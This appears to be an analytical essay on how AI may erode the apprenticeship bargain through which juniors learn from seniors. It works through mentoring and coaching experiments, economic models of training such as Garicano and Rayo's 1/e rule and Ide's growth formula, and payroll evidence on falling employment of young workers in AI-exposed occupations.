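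The agents had known who the best sellers were and believed their advice would help. One agent blamed an "intimidation factor" for not having asked. A worksheet and a free lunch were enough to overcome this, and the agent said the meetings provided an excuse to talk to one of the company's best sellers.

*Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?* reports a later experiment with 591 newly hired sales agents, which suggests that the people who most need help are the least likely to accept it. The company gave some recruits an experienced colleague as a mentor, to meet for half an hour a week over four weeks. It assigned mentors at random, in some training classes without asking anyone and in others only among recruits who said they were interested.

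When mentoring was compulsory, recruits with a mentor brought in 19% more revenue a day over their first two months than those without one, and a little under half of that gain lasted for six months. When it was voluntary, having a mentor made no difference to the recruits who volunteered. The 17% who declined sold much less than volunteers without a mentor, and in the compulsory classes, the recruits most like them gained the most from mentoring. The absence of these recruits from the voluntary scheme explains about a third of the difference in results between the two schemes. The rest may be because people took the compulsory scheme more seriously, since mentors and recruits met more often in it.

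Like the voluntary scheme, a chat assistant helps only people who ask. The junior who doesn't realise that borrowing is the real danger in a contract won't ask about it. A firm could have a model check every draft, just as colleagues at the retailer had to review every piece of code. But the model would need to flag what the partner noticed, and the junior would need to read its comments instead of just accepting its corrections.

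### Standards, motives and a good name

Some of what a senior supplies is harder to measure. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, argue that expertise includes telling excellent work from merely good work, knowing when to break the usual standard, answering for the result, and making amends when something goes wrong. In one example, a construction manager with 15 years' experience rejected a message that a model had drafted about a complicated problem. "That's not my voice," the manager said, adding that people would know the manager hadn't written it.

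A junior who watched this would learn that the manager's colleagues expected to hear from the manager personally. The junior might also start to care about that expectation after seeing that someone they respected did. A model can describe a profession's standards, often well, but it has no reputation with the colleagues who receive the message and won't have to face them afterward.

Rousse and Scapini argue this from examples and offer no measurements. In the contract example, a junior might learn what useful advice is by seeing the partner set the five-point review aside. It is not known whether a model's criticism would have the same effect. People may care less about disappointing a machine, or listen to it more calmly.

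A senior also lends the junior a reputation. Beane mentions an ancient marble statue that its sculptor signed as "Menelaos, the pupil of Stephanos". Surgeons in other departments let the urology residents operate partly because they knew that real experts were training them. An introduction can therefore get a junior more practice as well as a better job, and a model cannot vouch for anyone in this way.

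There is little evidence on how much such sponsorship is worth apart from the skill that comes with it. The engineers who left the retailer for better jobs may have had contacts who helped them, but they also wrote better code.

### Chess computers, Go programs and sales coaches

People trained with machines before language models existed. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studies chess computers, which went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until about 1989. It uses this difference to compare players who could buy one with players who couldn't, across more than 500,000 tournament games played between 1970 and 2000.

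Players in countries with chess computers gained about 11 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. That made a good player about 3% more likely to beat an opponent who had been their equal. The gain is an average over everyone in the region, including people who never used a chess computer, so it probably understates the effect on those who did. The gap between West and East opened after 1977 and closed after 1989, as one would expect if the computers caused it.

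Chess computers helped most where human partners were scarce, and only players weaker than the machines then on sale gained. The machines were less useful for learning to beat people, who sometimes blunder when tired or distracted. Computers rarely blundered, and players with access to them were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest building occasional human mistakes into training programs.

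Something similar could happen to a junior negotiator who practises against a model. If the model always answers questions and never gets angry, the junior would be unprepared for a client who dodges questions and loses their temper. However, a developer could tell the model to behave like a difficult client, which nobody could do with a chess computer in 1980.

In the board game Go, programs overtook every human player in 2016 and 2017, so even the best professionals could learn from them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The players made significantly better moves after such programs appeared. They also tried more moves that nobody had played before, so they were not simply repeating old human habits more accurately. But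 these players were already professionals, with the skill to judge a program's suggestions. Although the study shows that a machine can improve experts, it provides little evidence on whether a machine can train novices to become experts.

Luo, Qin and colleagues (2020) compared machine and human teachers directly, which neither game study did. In *Coaching Sales Agents?*, they randomly assigned 429 sales agents either a human coach or software that analysed their calls and gave feedback. Compared with a human coach, the software helped middle-ranking agents the most. The software gave the weakest agents more feedback than they could absorb, and the strongest disliked taking advice from a machine.

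When Luo and colleagues reduced the amount of feedback, weak agents improved substantially. In a further experiment with 451 of the weakest and strongest agents, the software found the mistakes and human managers, who knew how to talk about them, passed on its feedback. Both groups sold more this way than with either kind of coach alone.

That software was much cruder than current models, which can shorten their feedback on request and adjust their tone. In the newer trials with physics students and cover-letter writers, AI did at least as well as human teachers on what the tests measured. But the teaching in those trials lasted only hours and covered a skill already defined, whereas a senior teaches over years and often has to decide what the junior should learn next.

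### Whom juniors ask now

Juniors who can ask a model may stop asking their colleagues. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Many of them now first asked Claude, the company's model, questions they would once have asked a colleague. Some were glad not to take up other people's time, and others missed the contact. One senior engineer was sad that juniors came to them with questions less often, but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster.

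These are the impressions of people who work at the company that makes the model and use it more than almost anyone else. They also don't show which questions juniors now take to the model instead of a senior. If juniors ask the model how a command works and still ask a senior whether a design is sensible, they may have lost very little, and the senior might have more time for the harder question.

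In Ju and Aral's experiment, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), more than 2,000 people created advertisements, each with either a human partner or an AI agent. Those working with AI sent 18% fewer social messages, such as friendly remarks unrelated to the task. This is unsurprising when the partner is a machine, and the participants were strangers with no career in common. The experiment can't show whether people who work with AI also talk less to their human colleagues.

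In the study of the online retailer, sitting together led engineers to exchange more written feedback, although they could have written just as much from home. Small talk may matter because being on familiar terms seems to make it easier to ask a second question. If juniors get to know their colleagues by asking them quick questions, sending those questions to a model could reduce the more valuable conversations later, though nobody has measured this.

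### The case for the model as teacher

Many juniors never have an ideal senior, so comparing a model with one would be unfair. The surgeons in Beane's study shouted criticism across the operating theatre and gave the most practice to residents who needed it least. The best sales agents sat a few desks away from people who were afraid to approach them. At the retailer, a ten-minute walk was enough to reduce the help a new engineer received.

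A model avoids most of these problems. Juniors can use it at midnight and ask it the same thing ten times without worrying that it will think less of them. Gaessler and Piezunka quote a book in which the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, who grew up in Russia without chess computers, says that today's players have strong sparring partners who "never get tired". Chess computers helped isolated players more than those with plenty of tournaments nearby, and a model could likewise be most useful to juniors who work in small offices or whom the seniors overlook.

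Models can also supply practice on demand. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that simulated practice with AI could shorten the time it takes to master a skill and help people discover what they are good at. A resident could practice handling a rare complication that might otherwise take months to see. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much time this would save, but the chess results support the basic idea.

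The intimidated sales agent is the best example in favour of using a model. Embarrassment stopped agents from getting advice that would have raised their sales by perhaps a fifth, and asking a model removes the embarrassment. But the advice drew on what the best sellers knew about selling these particular products to these callers. A general model would lack that knowledge, though one trained on the company's own calls might pick it up, like the tool that learned from the best support agents.

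The objection from the mentoring experiment is harder to answer. The recruits who most needed help turned down a mentor who would have come to them for half an hour a week, and there is no clear reason to expect them to make good use of a model. Some may have feared looking incompetent, in which case a model would help. Others may not have realised how much they had to learn. AI advice could make that worse, since people in the film quiz hardly ever admitted not knowing once they could ask a model. Most assistants, apart from tutors that withhold answers, also do what the user asks, which isn't always what a learner needs.

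### Losing the work and losing the person

The residents at the second console still had an expert a few feet away, but they had lost the work they used to do together. The engineers at the retailer kept their work but lost the colleagues who sat near them. A language model could cause either loss. If a partner has a model review contracts, the partner no longer needs the junior's review, and the junior loses shared work as the residents did. If the junior still reviews contracts but takes every question to the model, the junior is more like an engineer whose team has moved to another building.

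The second loss is better measured. Distance from colleagues reduced the correction juniors received and made their code worse, and arranged conversations raised sales for months. But none of these studies replaced the colleague with a model, so the harm from doing so is still inferred. That harm is likely to be smallest where a model can give the same correction, as with an error in code, and largest for a recommendation or a sense of what a particular client expects, though there are no figures for those last two.

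For the first loss, Beane documented how much practice residents missed, but the main evidence of the effect on their skill is senior surgeons' opinions. In the programming and maths trials, people learned less when a tool did the part they would have learned from. The residents needed to operate, so neither a kinder or more available senior nor a model that explained each operation perfectly would have solved their problem.

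Losing the work is therefore probably harder to fix. A firm can tell people to meet for half an hour a week, and the sales company recovered the cost of doing so several times over. But to give juniors back the work, a firm would have to let them work slowly and make mistakes on tasks that a senior with a language model can do quickly.

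## Why firms train juniors, and how AI changes the bargain

A firm that lets a junior work slowly is paying for an education that the junior can take to another employer. The economist Gary Becker analysed this problem in the 1960s. If an accounting firm spends $100,000 training someone who can bring in $150,000 a year for any firm, a rival that spent nothing on training can offer a salary of nearly $150,000. The first firm has to match the offer or lose the accountant, and either way it never recovers its $100,000. The online retailer whose engineers left for better jobs after learning from their neighbours had much the same problem.

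Becker argued that juniors pay for general skills themselves, for example by accepting low wages. Under this apprenticeship bargain, a junior does cheap, useful work and learns the job in return. The economist Luis Garicano writes in *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, that a law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which more than covers the associate's salary.

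Juniors exchange work for training because they have no better way to pay for it. In an interview with Kellogg Insight, a business school's magazine, the economist Luis Rayo imagines a famous chef who wants $5 million to close the restaurant and train one person. No apprentice has that much. A promise to pay later is worth little, because a fully trained apprentice has no reason to keep it. The money is also hard to borrow, because a bank can't repossess knowledge if the apprentice defaults.

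*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) mentions several other reasons from earlier research why a firm might pay for general training. For instance, a firm can recover some of the cost if few employers compete for the same people, or if rivals can't tell how good a worker's training was. The paper's own explanation needs none of these conditions and depends instead on the senior teaching slowly.

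### Why the senior holds back

In Garicano and Rayo's model, a junior can leave at any time and use what they already know. A senior who teaches everything on the first day therefore gets nothing in return. The senior does better by holding back some knowledge, so that the junior stays to learn it, and by taking everything the junior produces in the meantime.

The published version, Garicano and Rayo's *Relational knowledge transfers* (2017), concludes that the senior first teaches the junior, for free, just enough to produce 1/e (about 37%) of a fully trained person's output. The junior then works in exchange for all further knowledge.

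A simplified version shows where the 37% comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces $100,000 a year, and both sides discount future money at a continuous rate of 10% a year. A junior who leaves today earns the value of their current output every year from then on. One who stays earns nothing until training ends, then $100,000 a year. To keep the junior from leaving, the senior can let the junior's output grow by no more than 10% a year, reaching $100,000 on the last day. If training lasts T years, the junior's annual output must start at $100,000 × e^(−0.1T).

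For the senior, the growth in the junior's output exactly offsets the discount for waiting. Every year of training is therefore worth the same in today's money, namely one year of the junior's starting output:

value to the senior = T × $100,000 × e^(−0.1T)

Longer training gives the senior more years of the junior's work, but the junior has to start at a lower output. Five years of training are worth about $303,000 to the senior, ten years $368,000 and fifteen years $335,000. Ten years is the best length for the senior, and the junior then starts at $36,800, or 1/e of full output. With a discount rate of 5%, the best length would be 20 years, but the junior would still start at 1/e of full output.

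In the model, the senior could pass on all this knowledge instantly, and the training lasts ten years only so that the junior can compensate the senior with work. Real skills take time to learn, so the model exaggerates how much of the junior's time is wasted. But it suggests that juniors do some of their years of routine work in exchange for training, rather than as part of it.

### A rising floor and a rising ceiling

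*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds AI to this bargain. AI can do work up to a certain level almost for free, so a junior below that level has no useful work to offer in return for training. As Rayo puts it in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". But AI may also help people with enough knowledge produce more, which would make completing the training more valuable. Rayo describes these two effects as a race between the floor and the ceiling.

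They measure the race by what they call the expertise leverage ratio:

ratio = output of a fully trained graduate / output of a novice who knows just enough to beat the AI

Garicano and Rayo prove that if this ratio is above e, training is at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI. If it is below e, the senior has less knowledge left to sell and training gets shorter.

The 1/e rule suggests why the threshold is e. With a ratio of 3, a novice who can just beat the AI produces a third of a graduate's output, or 33%. The senior would have started the junior at 1/e, or 37%, anyway, so AI takes over only work that the junior would never have done in exchange for training. With a ratio of 2, the AI's level is 50%. A junior who starts at 37% is then no use to the firm, so the senior must give away more knowledge at the start and has less left to exchange for the junior's work.

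The table adds AI to the lawyer example. It assumes that a junior below the AI's level is worth nothing to the firm and that one above it is worth their full output.

| Ratio | Junior's starting output | Length of training | Value to the senior today |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $37,000 | 10 years | $368,000 |
| 3 | $37,000 | 10 years | $368,000 |
| 2 | $50,000 | 6.9 years | $347,000 |
| 1.2 | $83,000 | 1.8 years | $152,000 |

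At a ratio of 2, the senior loses only about 6%, and the junior finishes three years sooner. Whether the firm still trains anyone depends on what it costs to recruit a junior and get them started. If that costs $200,000, the bargain still works at a ratio of 2 but not at 1.2. So when the ratio is below e, training is no longer guaranteed to be worthwhile, but it may still be.

It may even pay better than before. The table holds the graduate's output at $100,000, but suppose AI raises it to $150,000 and the floor to $75,000. The ratio is still 2, but training a junior is now worth about $520,000 to the senior.

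A firm would find the ratio hard to use because it would need to know what a trained person produces with AI and what the AI produces alone, and both keep changing. If the AI's output alone rises by just over 10% while the trained person's output with AI stays the same, a ratio of 3 falls below e. Models are improving so fast that a ratio above e when a junior starts training may fall below it before the training ends.

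### Every junior has a job, but with a worse teacher

Garicano and Rayo's model has one senior and one junior. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models a whole economy, where it matters which senior a junior works for. In this model, people spend half their careers as novices and half as experts. An expert needs several novices for routine tasks that machines cannot do, and each novice becomes as skilled as the expert they worked with.

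If there are 30 senior lawyers and 30 juniors, and each case needs three juniors, the ten best seniors employ all the juniors and the other 20 can't take on cases. If AI then does one third of the juniors' tasks, each case needs only two juniors, so the 15 best seniors can work. Output rises at once, and every junior still has a job. But ten of the juniors now learn from five seniors who were not previously good enough to run a case, and those juniors will later pass on what they learned.

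In the long run, output in Ide's model grows from one generation to the next by a factor of

(novices per working expert)^θ

where θ measures how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. If θ is 0.5, three juniors per senior give a factor of 1.73, or growth of 73% per generation. Two juniors give 1.41. The loss comes entirely from who teaches whom, so a count of entry-level jobs would miss it.

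Juniors compete for places with the best seniors by accepting low pay. But pay can't fall below zero, and juniors can't borrow against skills that no lender can verify or seize, so the best seniors can't charge for the full value of what they teach. When these seniors decide whether to replace a junior with software, they ignore some of the income that the junior, and later the junior's own trainees, would have earned, and so they automate too much. Ide thinks the same limit on pay helps explain why elite firms have so many more applicants than places (McKinsey accepts 0.6% of applicants), though firms also turn people away to select the most able.

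AI could also have the opposite effect. If it saved seniors so much time that each could run two cases at once, with two juniors on each, the best seniors would train four juniors instead of three. Ide considers this less likely so far, partly because payroll data show weaker employment among young workers in exposed jobs. The model predicts that AI will move juniors to weaker seniors, but there is little direct evidence on whether this has happened.

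A 2025 version of Ide's paper also considers AI assistants that give novices the kind of advice an expert would give. These assistants help people who missed out on training. But a junior who can earn most of a senior's income with an assistant has less reason to spend years on low pay learning to work without one.

### What the lost training might cost

The 2025 version estimates how much annual growth an economy would lose if AI took over part of the work that novices do. The loss in percentage points is

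loss = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is annual growth in output per person before AI, a is the share of novices' tasks that AI takes over, x is the share of growth that comes from people learning existing skills rather than from new ideas, and T is the number of years someone spends as a novice. Ide sets g at 2%, T at 20 years, θ at 0.5 and x at 0.65.

With these values, x^(1/θ) is 0.65², or 0.4225, and θ/T is 0.025. If AI automates 5% of entry-level tasks, the inner bracket is 1 − 0.05 × 0.4225, or 0.9789. Raising that to the power 0.025 gives 0.99947, so the loss is 102 × 0.00053, or about 0.05 percentage points a year. If AI automates 30%, the same steps give a loss of about 0.35 points, so growth falls from 2% to about 1.65%.

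These small losses accumulate. Ide compares them with other economists' forecasts that adopting AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% in total if it affects 5% of tasks, and 7% if it affects 30%. Under the formula, output after 20 years would be about 1.1% lower in the first case and 6.6% lower in the second. In both cases, the first generation to train under AI would lose roughly as much as its predecessors had gained, or more.

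Ide calls this an illustration rather than a forecast, and the inputs are rough. Ide set x by doubling the midpoint of estimates of how much growth comes from technology spreading between countries, assuming that spreading within a country matters just as much. With θ at 0.28, a value other economists have used, the loss from automating 30% of tasks drops from 0.35 points to less than 0.10. The calculation also leaves out any new junior jobs that AI creates and anything juniors learn from each other.

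But the 5% and 30% come from estimates that predate current models. If AI took over 60% of entry-level tasks, the formula would give a loss of 0.74 points a year.

### If the routine work taught nothing

Ide's baseline model assumes that every routine task a novice does alongside an expert is equally instructive, which few former juniors would accept. Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (2026) points out that new lawyers' early years were inconsistent, and that "apprenticeship" is a generous word for what they have often had. Ide accepts that if some tasks teach nothing, automating them could make firms more efficient without slowing growth.

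But Garicano and Rayo's problem would remain. In *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (Axios, 2026), law professor Nik Guggenberger says junior work has always served two purposes, billing and training. Suppose a junior spends four days a week on document review that teaches nothing and one day watching a partner negotiate. Automating the review would leave the learning intact, but the firm might stop hiring juniors because it would lose most of the work it gets in return for training them.

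Some routine work does teach. The programmers who fixed their own errors learned more about the new library, and *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, includes a reply arguing that judgement comes from this sort of "productive struggle". But nobody has measured how much a lawyer learns from the five-hundredth contract compared with the fifth. McKinsey describes a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders in which a third of employers said AI had already reduced the tasks from which juniors learn basic skills.

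Another assumption in both models is that juniors learn from people. The trials with physics students and cover letters showed that AI can teach some things at least as well. If AI could bring the junior lawyer up to $70,000 of output for free, the senior could sell only the training beyond that point. Training would last about 3.6 years, and its value to the senior would fall to $250,000. The junior would be better off because there would be less to pay for. But if the senior then decided that training wasn't worth the trouble, the junior would never learn what only the senior could teach, such as how a particular client behaves under pressure.

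The most important assumption is that today's skills will still be worth having. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) treat the devaluing of human expertise as a real possibility and propose ways for rich countries to hedge against it. They also note that a job is a bundle of tasks. A radiologist, for example, reads images, consults with patients and coordinates with other doctors. AI could therefore make one part of the training pointless while the rest keeps its value.

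If AI eventually did everything a graduate can do, Garicano and Rayo's ratio would fall to 1 and the bargain would end, but society might lose little. The lost training would still be a loss under Ide's formula, because future output in the model depends on experts' skill. Roberts and Wilkins (2026), in *The training crisis*, expect that dependence to continue, at least in law. They regard knowledge of the field as the scarcest ingredient in getting good results with AI, and AI is aimed at the work through which lawyers have acquired it. They are probably right about the next few years, since models still sometimes give wrong answers that only someone who knows the field would catch. It is much harder to say whether a junior who starts now will need the same knowledge in 2046.

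### Who would pay instead

If juniors can no longer cover the cost of their training by doing routine work, Kellogg Insight suggests that firms could require them to stay on at lower pay for an extended period after training. This costs the public nothing. But a fully trained junior would have no reason to keep that promise, so a court would have to enforce it. The junior would also carry the risk that AI overtakes the skill before they have finished paying for it. Someone who agrees at 23 to accept lower pay until 35, for example, could be in that position at 30.

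Rayo prefers better schooling, so that graduates can do more than the AI when they start work. He would teach general principles from several disciplines, which help people direct AI and judge its output. Silicon Continent adds practical subjects, such as diagnosing a model's errors and working out what causes what.

In the lawyer example, though, schooling helps less than one might hope. At a ratio of 2, the senior has to give away the first $50,000 of output with or without schooling. If a university teaches that part, the firm doesn't have to teach it but still has only the second $50,000 to sell. Schooling therefore makes training viable mainly by shifting the cost of getting a junior started from the firm to students or taxpayers. Universities would also have to teach judgement that people have usually learned at work.

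A subsidy can cover the shortfall. At a ratio of 1.2, the firm with start-up costs of $200,000 is $48,000 short, and a grant of that size would make training worthwhile again. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which Garicano cites, refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement. Such training is hard to certify because an inspector can check that a junior attended 40 meetings with a partner, but not whether the partner explained anything. Firms whose ratio is still above e would also collect money for training they would have provided anyway.

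Garicano also proposes that competing firms share the cost of training through an industry scheme. Members would then worry less about losing juniors to one another. But a firm that stayed out could still hire the people the others had trained, so the problem Becker described would remain.

In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) argue that private agreements between a firm and a junior cannot solve the whole problem. In their model, workers learn faster when the whole economy leaves them more tasks, which any single firm or worker has little influence over. A junior who offers to work for less can't change how much the rest of the industry automates. Firms therefore provide too little training, even when each firm's own bargain is profitable.

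They warn that a general tax on AI could backfire. Managers in their model use AI both to automate existing tasks and to develop new products and services, which give juniors new tasks to learn from. A tax on all AI would discourage both uses. They recommend taxing only the profits from automating existing tasks, and subsidising spending on new tasks at the same rate. The rate should be highest when the economy is close to automating away the work that people learn from.

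The proposal is sound within the model, which treats the two uses of AI as separate, but real firms often combine them. A law firm may use one subscription both to review contracts that juniors used to read and to offer small clients a service it previously couldn't afford to provide. Its accounts would not show how much of the profit came from each use, and it would have an incentive to describe as much of its spending as possible as new work.

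## What has happened to entry-level hiring

If AI can do the work that juniors used to offer in return for training, as Garicano and Rayo assume in their model, some firms should be hiring fewer juniors. The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, the largest American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could take over an occupation's tasks, and divides them into fifths. Software developers and customer service agents are in the most exposed fifth, and home health aides are near the bottom, according to a monthly dashboard that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs on similar data.

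Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate from these figures that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

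Suppose each group of occupations started with 100 young workers. By June 2026, the exposed group would have had 89 and the other group 110. The exposed group would therefore have been 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the other group (21 ÷ 110).

Almost half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Of every 1,000 young workers, about 570 started in exposed occupations. Young people's employment fell by 11% in those occupations (about 63 jobs) and grew by 10% in the others (43 jobs). In total, it fell by only 2%, though employment grew in every older age group. The loss of training may be larger than the loss of jobs, because a graduate who becomes a home health aide instead of a junior programmer is employed but isn't learning to program.

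### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire when someone appeared on a firm's payroll who had not been there the month before, and a separation when someone disappeared from it. Separations fell after 2022, whereas they would have risen if firms had been dismissing juniors to replace them with software. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so the difference in employment between them came from hiring.

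*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a firm can also shrink its junior staff by not replacing people who leave. The juniors it already has keep their jobs, but the people it would have hired as replacements miss out. The paper also cites French evidence of fewer hires and fewer terminations among young workers in highly exposed jobs.

Base pay hardly changed, and young recruits' starting pay showed no obvious relationship with exposure. Juniors whose work had lost value might have accepted lower wages to get hired, but wages may be slow to adjust. The records also exclude bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of pay in these occupations.

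### Handing work over or sharing it

High exposure could mean that a model replaces junior workers or helps them. To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by task and by whether the user hands the task over or works on it with the model.

Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over to a language model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing tasks over. The difference shrank steadily with age and was close to zero for people over 50. Where people more often worked with the model, young workers' employment did not fall in the same way, and employment of people over 40 grew slightly faster. More recent data on Claude use showed the same result for handing tasks over and a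 mixed result for working with the model.

This is the study's best evidence that AI itself has played a part, since higher interest rates, for example, would not obviously hurt young people mainly in jobs where users delegate to Claude. But people may delegate most where firms had already standardised the work, and firms could have been cutting or outsourcing such jobs anyway.

### Codified and tacit occupations

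Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have, and makes the tacit knowledge of experienced workers more valuable. To examine this, they gave GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, the titles and descriptions of 7,514 jobs. The model scored each job from 1 to 10 on how much the work relied on codified knowledge and, in a separate request, on tacit knowledge. The instructions listed mathematics, law, medicine and programming as examples of codified knowledge, and management, negotiation, coaching and mechanical repair as examples of tacit knowledge.

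The researchers averaged the scores within each occupation, then called the occupation high or low on each scale by comparing it with the average for all workers. An occupation could be high on both. (This is the method in the paper's appendix. The main text describes another, which relies on how much formal education, work experience and on-the-job training an occupation requires, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

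*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that employment fell among young workers in highly codified occupations and rose among experienced workers in highly tacit ones. In comparisons of occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the rise among experienced workers held, but the fall among young workers was no longer statistically significant. The codified score may therefore do little more than identify jobs that require a degree.

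Scoring whole occupations also hides how tacit knowledge varies within an occupation, which is the difference that matters most for training. Medicine counts as codified because medical schools teach it, yet radiologists cannot explain their first impression of a mammogram. A new lawyer and a partner get the same score, although the partner has far more tacit knowledge. The results are consistent with models having mastered textbook knowledge first, but they do not show that models lack the partner's judgement or that firms keep partners for that judgement.

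### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. They give several reasons for caution, the most important of which is education. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to about 9 points.

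Which figure is better depends on why education matters. If graduates are struggling for a reason unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the effect of AI. But if AI harms graduates' prospects because it can do what they learned at college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect. The data can't show which explanation is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few similar jobs to compare.

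Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom and had happened by November 2022. The other 17 points are harder to explain as a return to normal.

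Even so, the early part of those 17 points may have had other causes. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by the same researchers, compares occupations within the same firm, so that a firm's general troubles don't count as an effect of AI, and finds that the decline became significant only in 2024. These within-firm estimates are also sensitive to changes in the data. In August 2025 the researchers put the decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations at about 11%. With the same rules for choosing firms but newer and better-processed data, the estimate is about 5% and could be due to chance, although the decline in the next fifth is still about 12%.

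The sample is another problem, because it contains many large firms and few with under ten employees, and covers only firms that remained ADP clients throughout. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in a large government survey, small enough to be chance. The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, partly because the government changed how it weights its survey. The American evidence for a decline is therefore much stronger for office work than for the economy as a whole.

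### Remote work and the business cycle

Jobs exposed to AI can often be done from home. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI and weaker junior hiring largely disappears after accounting for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires, but remote work did not. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and measured the seniority of the role instead of the worker's age.

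Remote work is still a plausible cause. At the online retailer, young engineers got much less feedback when they sat apart from their colleagues, and a firm that can't easily train juniors has less reason to hire them.

Another way to isolate AI's effect is to compare firms that adopt it with firms that don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger did this using American CVs and job advertisements, and also found fewer people entering junior roles. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have been changing their hiring.

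Danish research that measures adoption directly found no such effect. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys about chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on either, for workers who used chatbots or for workplaces that adopted them, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The surveys covered 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, according to RFBerlin's summary of the same title. The summary adds that early-career jobs did decline in exposed Danish occupations, but that firms adopting AI did not drive the decline.

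This evidence seriously challenges the view that AI has already displaced juniors, because it is based on what firms did rather than on what a model could do in principle. The records end in December 2024, before the recent growth in agents that can complete whole tasks. That cutoff doesn't fully explain the contrast with the American data, where the gap was already visible by then. But the comparison could miss firms that had not adopted AI but stopped hiring juniors because they expected to adopt it.

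Elsewhere the results are also mixed. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) found that private-sector employment in Norway grew by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 0.3% in the least exposed between October 2022 and February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a British study in which highly exposed firms slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors.

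In *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand*, European Central Bank economists Chaloupka and Dias Da Silva (2026) used the past relationship between economic growth and employment to test whether youth employment in the euro area was weaker than a slow economy would predict. Overall, it was broadly in line with the prediction, after unusually strong hiring in 2022 and 2023. The main exception was information and communication technology, where employment of people under 25 fell by 18.6% in three years, more than the sector's output would explain. They conclude that there is not yet enough evidence to attribute the pattern to AI or remote work.

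Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reviews several more studies that found little effect. Researchers at the German employment institute IAB found a negative link between AI exposure and the employment of people in their twenties, but it was small enough to be due to chance, and they consider the recession the main cause. An International Monetary Fund study of 110 economies found that job advertisements declined in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, concluded that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited" (quoted in Catrinescu).

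Comparing similar jobs removes much of this conflict. Both American sources show a large gap in white-collar industries, and the euro area's unexplained weakness is largest in technology. National averages could hide a decline of this kind, because most young people do other work. The IMF's result is harder to reconcile with the American one. If firms are advertising for fewer senior staff too, they may need fewer people in these occupations at every level of experience.

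### What managers say they would do

Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in summer 2026. The managers imagined a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. For a random half, the work was standardised, such as maintaining data. For the rest, it was complex and required judgement and knowledge of context, such as preparing individual recommendations. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), managers rated their willingness to use AI instead of hiring at about 3.2 for standardised work and about half a point lower for complex work.

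Managers therefore respond to the work itself, not just the label "entry-level". A firm that gave its juniors harder tasks might have more reason to keep hiring them. However, the managers were describing a hypothetical decision, with no wages or applicants to consider.

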